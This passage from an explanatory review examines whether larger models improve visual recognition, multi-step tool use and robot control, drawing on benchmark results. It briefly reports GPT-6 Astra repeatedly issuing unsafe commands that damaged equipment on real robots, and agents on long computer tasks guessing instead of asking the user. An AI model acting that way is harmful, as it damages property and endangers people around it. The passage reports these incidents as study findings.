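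This is a correlation across concepts, and some rare things may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. Later work has mostly extended the finding. Uselis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiedemer and colleagues that also links performance to how often concepts appear in training. For developers, the finding means that collecting more ordinary web images is an inefficient way to improve results on rare objects, because most of the additional images will show common ones.

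### What the strongest models gained

Newer models nevertheless do much better on visual questions. In the test by Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% with pictures, GPT-5 scored 86% and GPT-5.1 scored 90%. Over the same releases, the gap between scores with text and scores with pictures shrank from 22 points to 8. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with pictures, 93%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 91%. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

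The developers have not published these models' sizes, so the gains cannot be credited to added parameters. Reasoning training is a more likely explanation for much of the narrowing. Reasoning models averaged a gap of 10 points in this test, compared with 25.5 for the others, and the Qwen3-VL results show a similar difference between models of the same size. Newer releases did not always have smaller gaps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a gap of 19.5 points, compared with 14 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

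Most of the pictures in that test show a single recognisable thing, so it barely tests precise perception. Estimating the distance in metres to a point in a photograph requires much finer use of the image. Specialised vision models do this very accurately, but general vision-language models have done it poorly. *DepthLM* fine-tuned small vision-language models, without changing their architecture, on photographs in which only some points had known distances. It marked the point in question on the image and corrected for differences between cameras. The resulting models were more than twice as accurate as most leading vision-language models, despite being much smaller.

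## Does size make tool use reliable?

A tool is a program that a language model can use, such as a web search or a command that changes a customer's order. The model writes a tool call, which names the tool and supplies its arguments (the details it needs). The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. Larger models write better single calls, but a useful agent has to get a series of calls right every time.

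### One return, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of tool use built from customer-service tasks. The agent can read and change a shop's or an airline's database, must follow a written policy, and talks to a customer played by another language model.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions of each. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and change nothing else.

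| Step | What the agent should do | Possible error | Draws mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool | Look up the order before changing it | Call a tool that doesn't exist | Stored knowledge of how such tools work |
| Fill in the arguments | Copy the order and item numbers from earlier results | Invent an item number | Tracking what it has found |
| Read the result | Find the cheapest chair in stock | Pick one that is sold out | Both |
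| Revise | Drop the exchange, since the return saves more | Carry out the exchange first, which blocks the return | Tracking the order and the rules |
| Stop | Finish after the return and after giving both amounts | Finish with part of the request undone | Tracking what remains |

Errors in the first step can come from stored knowledge that doesn't fit the task. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that small models call plausible but non-existent tools when the real names differ from those they learned in training. On several subtasks, giving the tools names that the model tends to produce worked better than further training.

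Yao and colleagues read 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o, the best model they tested, had failed. In 55% of them, the agent passed a wrong argument to a tool or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it made the wrong kind of call, often because it had ignored a rule, and in 19% it completed only part of the request.

A model's stored knowledge can largely replace written rules that match common sense. Without the written policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61% to 57% on retail tasks, but from 33% to 11% on airline tasks, whose rules are harder to guess. The weaker GPT-3.5's rate on airline tasks fell only from 11% to 10%, so it had hardly been using the rules.

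### Single calls and whole conversations

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has single-turn questions, in which the model must choose the right tool and arguments in one reply, and 800 multi-turn conversations, in which later requests depend on what earlier calls changed. Some of these conversations leave out a detail or a tool that the model needs. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) reports single-turn and multi-turn scores for two sizes of Qwen3 and for EGPO-4B, a small model that its researchers trained to use tools.

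| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.2% | 15.8% | 62 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 84.2% | 47.5% | 37 |
| EGPO-4B | 84.9% | 56.3% | 29 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is only 6 points ahead of the 4-billion-parameter model on single calls but 32 points ahead on conversations. Part of this larger gap comes from small errors compounding over several calls. If errors were independent, the smaller model's scores would correspond to conversations of about 7.5 calls. With its better single-call accuracy, the larger model would then complete under 30% of them, but it completed 47.5%. The larger model therefore seems to have another advantage in conversations, perhaps in tracking what has changed.

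However, the two Qwen3 models come from different releases, so training may account for some of the difference. EGPO-4B shows how much training can matter. With an eighth of the parameters, it matches the 32-billion-parameter model in single-call accuracy and does better on conversations.

The effect of size is clearer in the xLAM-2 family, because its developers trained every model on the same kind of synthetic conversations. *APIGen-MT* (2025) reports multi-turn scores of 43% with 1 billion parameters, 56% with 3 billion, 69% with 8 billion and 75% with 70 billion. The largest model scored 73% to 88% on three kinds of single-turn question, so the gap between its single-turn and multi-turn scores was small. But the models did not all start from the same base model, so this comparison is not fully controlled either.

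*UniToolCall* (2026) applied the same training recipe to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Training generally improved accuracy on questions that need one tool call, by as much as 26 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. On questions that need a chain of calls, that model's score fell from 22.8% to 21.0%. Training a model to write better calls may therefore not improve its ability to chain them.

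These results suggest that larger models can have a much smaller gap between single calls and conversations, but not that size alone closes it, because none of the BFCL results above varies only the parameter count. Small differences on this test are also weak evidence. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) compared pairs of equivalent runs by the same open models and found that between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations switched between pass and fail.

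### Succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model succeeds consistently on the same tasks. A shop that handles the same kind of return thousands of times needs to know this. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If researchers try each task n times and c attempts succeed, they can estimate it as

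pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls, so the two can give opposite impressions of the same agent.

Suppose an agent succeeds every time on half of its tasks and 80% of the time on each task in the other half. Its average success rate is 90%. The chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task is 100% in the first half and 0.8^8, or about 17%, in the second, so pass^8, the average across all tasks, is about 58%. If the agent instead succeeded 90% of the time on every task, its average success rate would be the same but pass^8 would be only 43%.

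GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in 2024, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

### Current results on customer service

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tau-bench and found a scoring flaw that had hidden much of the effect of size. When a model gave an empty reply or a badly formed tool call, the scoring software repeated the attempt up to three times. If the error persisted, it left the attempt out of the average instead of counting it as a failure. The smallest Qwen3.5 model ended half of its airline attempts with an empty reply, yet officially scored 93%, higher than the largest.

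The table shows the English-language scores after Yano and colleagues corrected this flaw. The telecom tasks come from a later version of the test, in which the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection and the customer must do some of the steps.

| Qwen3.5 model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telecom, original scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 98.7% |
| 9 billion | 74.0% | 72.2% | 80.1% | 96.5% |
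| 27 billion | 81.3% | 85.4% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| 397 billion (17 billion active) | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

Larger models did better in every domain, with the biggest gains between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The largest model scored only 1 to 5 points higher than the second largest, although it has almost 15 times as many parameters in total. It is a mixture of experts, however, and has fewer active parameters than the second largest. Faulty tasks may also hide part of the gain. About a tenth of the airline and retail tasks had no solution or no single right answer, which limited how high any model could score. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no changes, the two largest models scored 86% and 93%.

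These models compare well with leading closed ones. On the same English test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% on airline tasks, 81% on retail and 85% on telecom. On the Japanese version, which also repairs the faulty tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best overall results, including 99% on telecom.

Yano and colleagues report averages over three attempts, not pass^k. Pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, can't be higher than the average and, if attempts are independent, is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, pass^8 would therefore be between 89% and 98.5% on telecom tasks and between 32% and 87% on airline tasks. The telecom range implies fairly reliable performance, but the airline range is too wide to show whether the model is reliable on those tasks.

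### Finishing a job on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long tasks in ordinary computer programs, which they view through screenshots. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's instructions, find the right amount among messy receipts and recover the employee's details from an old report. A new email then changes what the claim should contain, and an inconsistency in the records means that the agent should ask the user before submitting. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task.

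A program checks each result against an average of 27 checkpoints. Partial scoring gives credit for each part done correctly, while full completion requires the maximum score. The first three models in the table could make several tool calls at once, and the others made one at a time.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
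| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's more recent score of 72.6% uses partial scoring, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%. We also can't tell much from this score about how many tasks Astra finished. The share could be anywhere from zero, if it left something undone in every task, to 72.6%, if it got no credit for the tasks it didn't finish. Partial scores and completion rates can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

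Even two partial scores may not be comparable if the agents had different tools. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, can run operating system commands as well as click and type in programs, while most of the official results come from agents that can only click and type. The software around a model affects scores here, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

Full completion fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. The agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, and rarely because they couldn't click the right button or write code. They also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from their own mistakes.

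*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress depends less on larger models than on agents that can keep track of a whole task and correct their errors. This is a reasonable reading of the failures, but the study did not isolate the effect of model size. Larger models may be better at keeping track of a task. Sinha and colleagues found that they were better at keeping a running total, though still prone to self-conditioning.

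### Adding agents instead of parameters

Developers can also enlarge a system by having several agents share a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total number of working rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than a single agent.

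| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, so there was little work to divide. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object, while a team spent its limited rounds assigning these steps and reporting back.

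Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's cases. This threshold is rough. One kind of team improved slightly on the office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63%, and the formula behind the estimate explains only 37% of the variation in performance. The type of task may also explain part of the pattern, since the Minecraft tasks had both a high single-agent score and steps that were hard to divide.

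Stronger models generally did better both alone and in teams. But Kim and colleagues ranked the models by a general index of ability, not by parameter count, so the results show how the value of extra agents changes with ability but not with size.

### Small models trained on tools

A small model can beat a much larger one at a narrow part of tool use. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to pick the tools a request needs from a large collection. The model divides the request into parts, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each part, and the model picks one of them. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every needed tool and no others.

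The trained models were compared with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters and received solved examples in its prompt but no extra training. The same models were then tested, without retraining, on four other collections. The table gives Maverick's best result from several ways of organising the search.

| Tool collection | Maverick, 402 billion | Trained Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Trained Qwen3, 8 billion |
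|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3, used in training | 30.6% | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| ToolBench G2, about 9% of tools shared with G3 | 20.8% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Gorilla | 16.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CRAFT | 47.9% | 67.9% | 69.0% |
| TaskBench | 80.6% | 63.1% | 72.8% |

On the collection used in training, even the smallest model beat Maverick. Training mattered more than size: it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 41.5%, while increasing the trained model from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters added only 4 points.

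The advantage carried over to three of the four other collections. Maverick did better on TaskBench, where requests come from unfamiliar fields and need several tools, but only when it searched without first dividing the request into parts. When it had to divide the request, it scored 60% at best, below both trained models in the table. Zhou and colleagues conclude that dividing a request requires some knowledge of its subject. Gorilla and CRAFT don't test this because their requests need only one tool each.

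This compares small models trained for the task with a general model that wasn't, so it doesn't show that size is useless. Maverick also generated the examples for the first stage of the small models' training. When both sizes get the same training, the larger model can still score higher. *ISE* (2026) trained Qwen3 on multi-turn tasks, which raised its overall BFCL score from 40.1% to 45.4% with 8 billion parameters and from 43.1% to 47.9% with 32 billion. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the larger model before training, but lower than the larger model after training.

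Picking the right tools is also only the first step in the loop. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to make tool calls, then tested them on BFCL's unfamiliar tools. Neither model completed more than about 15% of the multi-turn conversations with any reported training method.

How a model learns its tools affects how it handles new ones. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found that a model trained only on correct examples tended to choose tools similar to those it already knew, even when a task needed different ones. Training it to try tools out before relying on them helped most with unfamiliar tools.

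## Do larger models control robots better in unfamiliar settings?

A robot that misjudges the position of a cup by two centimetres may knock it to the floor, whereas an agent that makes a bad tool call can often correct it and try again. Almost any use of a robot outside the laboratory also involves some distribution shift, because the objects, rooms and lighting differ from those in its training data.

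Many robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers build them around a vision-language model, called the backbone. Recordings of robots at work are scarce and expensive, so developers hope that what the backbone learned from images and text will help in situations the recordings don't cover. If it does, a larger backbone should help most in unfamiliar settings.

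### From camera images to movements

*Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model with a typical design. A backbone with about 4 billion parameters turns the images and the instruction into lists of numbers. A second network with 1.15 billion parameters, the action part, turns these into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. An instruction like "pick up the red cup" is only a few tokens long, but the movement may consist of hundreds of joint positions, so the action part has to supply a lot of detail that the instruction leaves out.

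The action part usually learns by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a movement that a person demonstrated with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × demonstrated movement

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network receives a mixture of the two and learns to predict the demonstrated movement minus the noise, which is the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the demonstrated movement is 10 millimetres and the noise is 2. Halfway between them, the mixture is 6 and the correct prediction is 8. In use, the network starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the directions it predicts. Starting from 2, four steps of 2 millimetres, each a quarter of the predicted 8, lead to 10.

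Flow matching works for tasks that have several good solutions. If half the demonstrations go round a vase on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average movement would hit the vase. A network trained with flow matching can take either route, depending on the starting noise.

The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and repeats the process. This gives it regular chances to correct itself, but each chunk depends on images taken before it began.

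### Testing for memorised movements

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table or in a kitchen. Its test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so a policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) can score well by repeating memorised movements. For example, if a bowl is always in roughly the same place, the policy can reach it with little use of the camera images.

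LIBERO-PRO (2025) changes the objects, surroundings and other features of the LIBERO tasks. It found that policies with excellent LIBERO scores could fail almost completely after such changes. Some kept making the same grasp when an irrelevant object replaced the target or when the instruction was nonsense.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, used both tests to compare backbones of 2 to 552 billion parameters. They left the backbones unchanged and trained only the action part, which had the same design and random starting values each time, except for an input layer sized to match the width of the backbone's output. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. "Goal" and "Object" are two groups of LIBERO tasks, and the policies had no extra training for the changed versions.

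| Backbone | Familiar LIBERO tasks | Goal, new surroundings | Goal, new objects | Object, new surroundings | Average on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6 | 11.6 | 44.2 | 12.6 | 22.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7 | 20.6 | 37.6 | 11.8 | 23.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7 | 32.6 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
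| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0 | 19.2 | 38.8 | 32.4 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1 | 47.8 | 56.4 | 31.2 | 45.1 |

On familiar tasks, scores rose with size in both the Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 families. On changed tasks, the larger Qwen3-VL model did worse on average than the smaller one. It did better with new objects, but its success in new surroundings fell by half. Cosmos-Reason2 improved from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but not beyond that.

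Each figure for the changed tasks comes from 500 attempts, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain Qwen3-VL's fall. But Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, and another training run could have given a different result. When Cosmos-Reason2 went from 8 to 32 billion parameters, its score fell 13 points in one kind of new surroundings and rose 9 in the other. Differences of this size may therefore be due as much to chance in training as to the number of parameters.

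### The jump to 552 billion parameters

The 552-billion-parameter policy scored 14 points higher than the next best on the changed tasks, but led by only 2 points on familiar tasks. It therefore seems to have some effective robustness, meaning that it does better on changed tasks than its score on familiar tasks would predict. However, that prediction usually comes from a line fitted across many policies, and these six are too few and too similar to establish one, since all score above 90% on familiar tasks.

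There is reason to doubt that parameter count explains the jump. A 16-fold increase, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, raised the average on changed tasks by 7 points in one model family and lowered it by 7 in the other. A 17-fold increase, from 32 to 552 billion, came with a gain of 15 to 22 points. Size might start to matter only beyond some threshold. But the second increase also involved a change of model family, and family can matter even at equal size, since the two 32-billion-parameter backbones differ by 7 points.

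DeepSeek's model also differs from the others in being a mixture of experts. ScaleVLA runs only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, because the action part takes its input from that point. The policy therefore never uses all 552 billion parameters. The smaller backbones also stop partway through.

It also typically receives 568 input tokens per observation, compared with 212 for the others. If the extra tokens carry more visual detail, the action part may get information that the smaller models' image encoders have lost. Yu and colleagues did not test a smaller backbone with as many tokens, or a smaller DeepSeek model, so their comparison cannot separate these explanations.

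Two other simulated tests show a similar pattern, with smaller gains. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, the four backbones with 2 to 32 billion parameters succeeded in 43% to 46% of attempts in RoboCasa's unfamiliar kitchens, while the 552-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 55%. On DexJoCo, where two robot hands have to work together, the largest backbone scored 24.4% under the broadest scene changes and the best smaller one scored 22.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

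A model can score high on familiar tasks without a large backbone. *Qwen-VLA* reports 97.9% on LIBERO with a backbone of about 4 billion parameters, slightly above ScaleVLA's 96.1%. Its training covered both the backbone and the action part, using a broad mixture of robot, human and simulated movements. Its success rate averaged 76.9% on a real two-armed robot in unfamiliar conditions, but that figure can't be compared with ScaleVLA's because the tasks were different.

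### Learning from few demonstrations

Larger backbones have a clearer advantage when robot data are scarce. Yu and colleagues trained policies on 5 to 50 demonstrations of each LIBERO Goal task. The first three backbones in the table belong to the Cosmos-Reason2 family.

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
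| 10 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| 25 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 97.6 |
| 50 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 |

Increasing the backbone from 2 to 32 billion parameters within one model family raised success by 28 points with 10 demonstrations and by 10 points with 50. The largest backbone did slightly better with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50.

However, these policies all trained for only 5,000 updates, and the small backbone needed more. With five demonstrations and 20,000 updates, its success rate rose to 67% while the largest backbone's stayed at 77%, which reduced the gap from 38 points to 10. On the LIBERO Long tasks, which require several steps in a row, the longer training reduced the gap from 38 points to 21. Much of the largest backbone's apparent ability to learn from less data was therefore an ability to learn in fewer updates, although some advantage remained. The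 standard LIBERO training also used 5,000 updates, so the LIBERO-PRO results may understate what the smaller backbones can do.

### Plugging in a charger

Yu and colleagues also tested three policies on a real two-armed robot. One arm picks up a phone charger and hands it to the other, which plugs it into a power strip. In the familiar layouts, the charger lay within a few centimetres of its usual training position. In the unfamiliar ones, the researchers moved or turned the charger, or moved the power strip.

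| Backbone | Familiar layouts | Unfamiliar layouts | Median time, familiar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 147 seconds |
| π0.5, a smaller model already trained on robot data | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 132 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 114 seconds |

The largest backbone succeeded most often in both familiar and unfamiliar layouts, but in unfamiliar ones it succeeded only three more times than the smallest, which could easily be chance. It succeeded only one more time than π0.5 in each setting, so π0.5's earlier training on robot data seems to have made up for most of the difference in size. The largest backbone's success rate also fell more when the layout changed, from 90% to 53%, compared with 40% to 33% for the smallest. These percentages are very rough because there were so few trials.

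All the failures in familiar layouts happened while the robot was inserting the plug, the step that needs the most precision. The average error of the predicted movements on held-out demonstrations did not reveal this problem. It was 0.0095 with the smallest backbone and 0.0094 with the largest. Most of a demonstration is reaching and carrying, where small errors hardly matter, so a policy can have a low average error and still miss the socket.

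### More parameters or more robot data

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison of model sizes. Xiaomi's robotics team trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours of recordings, which people made with handheld grippers that capture hand movements without a robot. All three models use Qwen3-VL backbones, but the part that produces actions grew along with the backbone.

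Larger models predicted new recordings with less error, but model size made less difference than the amount of data. When the 5.1-billion-parameter model was trained on only an eighth or a quarter of the recordings, its error on new ones fell and then rose, a sign that it had begun to memorise the training recordings. The team concluded that a few billion parameters may already be enough for this dataset, and that the amount of data was the main constraint.

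The team then trained each model further on robot data and tested it on real robots in new environments with new objects. The tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. All four had appeared in training, so the test did not cover new kinds of task.

| Parameters | Hours of handheld-gripper recordings | Success in unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | 0 | 26% |
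| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

In this test, model size mattered about as much as the amount of data over the range studied. Compared with the 5.1-billion-parameter model with 20,000 hours of recordings, halving the model's size lowered the success rate by 14 points, and halving the data lowered it by 6. Doubling the model's size raised it by 4 points. The first 2,500 hours of recordings made the largest difference, doubling the success rate.

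This result favours larger models more than ScaleVLA's results below 32 billion parameters do. One possible reason is that Xiaomi's team trained the backbones on movements, while Yu and colleagues left theirs unchanged. A larger backbone may need such training, and a lot of data, before its extra capacity helps a robot in a new room, but neither study tested this. Xiaomi's team did not report the same comparison in familiar rooms, so it is unclear whether larger models narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings.

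New combinations of known skills remained difficult even after training on the full collection of over 100,000 hours. On RoboCasa365, a larger set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks, 57% of longer tasks it had trained on and 32% of longer tasks that combined skills in new ways. The best earlier result on these new combinations was 15%.

More hours of recordings usually also bring more rooms and objects, so Xiaomi's results cannot show which of these matters. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) separated them by varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations. Success in new environments with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Once a policy had enough demonstrations for each environment and object, more made little difference,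 much as Uselis and colleagues found for images. A developer with a fixed recording budget would therefore usually do better to record in more homes than to record longer in each.

### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

In autumn 2026, several groups left out the action part and had GPT-6 Astra choose the movements. Astra receives camera images and the current position of the robot's arms, then writes where a gripper should go next. Ordinary geometry software converts this target into joint angles. After the arm moves, Astra receives new images and chooses again. Astra's size is not public, so these studies can't measure the effect of parameter count, but they test how well a general model can control a robot without robot-specific training by the researchers.

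*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Across 2,100 attempts, Astra achieved a higher average success rate than any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares Astra with the best of these, DM0.5, and with Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
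|---|---|---|---|
| Changed objects and layouts | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Precise movements | 4.0% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 13.9% |

Astra did best where the robot had to interpret a new scene or instruction, and worst where it had to move precisely. It arranged number tiles to make the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised policy reached 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy, and in one attempt it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra also received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark scores it.

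With the same software, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, so Astra's result doesn't extend to leading language models in general. DeepSeek-Flash did poorly even though a model from the same Flash line was the best backbone in ScaleVLA. A model may contain information useful for controlling a robot but be unable to turn it into movements on its own.

A study by the robotics company Galbot, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), compared familiar and unfamiliar tasks more directly. It tested Astra and π0.5 from the same starting positions in simulated kitchens. On single tasks that π0.5 had been trained on, π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts and Astra in 7. On longer tasks that were new to π0.5, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 25 attempts and Astra in 14. When Astra could also use π0.5's suggestions, its successes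 rose on the familiar tasks but fell to 9 on the new ones, perhaps because π0.5's suggestions for the new tasks were poor.

Galbot's team also ran ten tasks from RoboLab, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 for π0.5. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts alone and 48% when combined with π0.5. In the combined system, π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements and Astra corrected the rest. The specialised policy thus helped most on tasks that it had trained on and that involved difficult contact between the robot and objects.

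Astra was much weaker when it had to coordinate many joints at once. When it tried to keep a cylinder turning in a robot hand, the cylinder was within the required angle less than 1% of the time, compared with 77% for a controller trained for that task. Astra usually held on to the cylinder but failed to reposition the fingers. It also never reached the goal in five attempts to walk a humanoid robot through an obstacle course.

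In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92%) at tasks that require memory, such as counting repeated actions or keeping track of hidden objects. The best specialised policy on the public leaderboard succeeded 61% of the time, and people choosing from a menu of ready-made skills succeeded about 91% of the time.

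### More attempts in simulation, fewer on real robots

The highest scores come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers 12 benchmarks. Before each test, Astra studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and prepared notes, reference movements and small programs for itself. The researchers then allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, it succeeded in 82% of RoboDojo attempts and scored close to the maximum on the LIBERO tests, including LIBERO-PRO.

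The additional steps roughly tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. The RoboDojo results all come from one model with a fixed number of parameters, but they range from 22% to 82% depending on the tasks, the preparation and the time allowed. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that each early Astra study gives only a partial account because it focuses on particular tests or settings.

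Preparation helped less as the test tasks became less similar to the demonstrations. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example of each task in a different layout, and its success rate fell from 23% to 18% with images and to 13% with a written description. Astra may have copied positions from the example that did not fit the new scene, though the researchers could not confirm this.

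Letting a model try repeatedly is much harder on real robots, where a mistake can break something. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports tests on eight real robot set-ups, in which Astra did particularly well at grasping objects on a table and sometimes moved a camera for a better view before acting. It struggled with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks.

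Speed is another obstacle. In Galbot's walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, or almost three hours in total. The simulator paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over. The specialised planner that Astra replaced needs about 0.08 seconds per plan. Even in slower tasks, people or objects may have moved by the time Astra responds.

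Direct control is also expensive. Galbot's 50 RoboDojo attempts with Astra alone used 1.13 billion tokens, nearly all of them repeated input, which costs less to process. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a rule of thumb of about a dollar per million tokens, which puts each attempt at roughly $23.

A large backbone inside a vision-language-action model avoids most of this delay because it doesn't write out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues measured a median of 0.22 seconds per action chunk with the 552-billion-parameter backbone and 0.11 seconds with the 2-billion-parameter one. The larger backbone needed four graphics processors instead of one. On the real robot, the policy with the larger backbone took longer to produce each chunk than either of the other policies but finished successful attempts sooner, mainly because it spent less time getting the plug into the socket.

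## What improves these tasks besides parameters?

Some of the largest gains so far came without any change in model size. DeepSeek-R1, for example, could add up lists more than fifteen times as long as DeepSeek-V3 could, although both use the same underlying model. Developers can improve performance with more varied training data, reinforcement learning, more inference compute, or designs that run the same layers repeatedly. Larger models may make better use of these methods.

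### More varied data

With more varied training data, fewer test cases are unfamiliar. Variety also makes shortcuts less useful, because a shortcut that works for one kind of example often fails for another. Varied data explained most of CLIP's robustness and helped robots more than extra recordings from the same homes.

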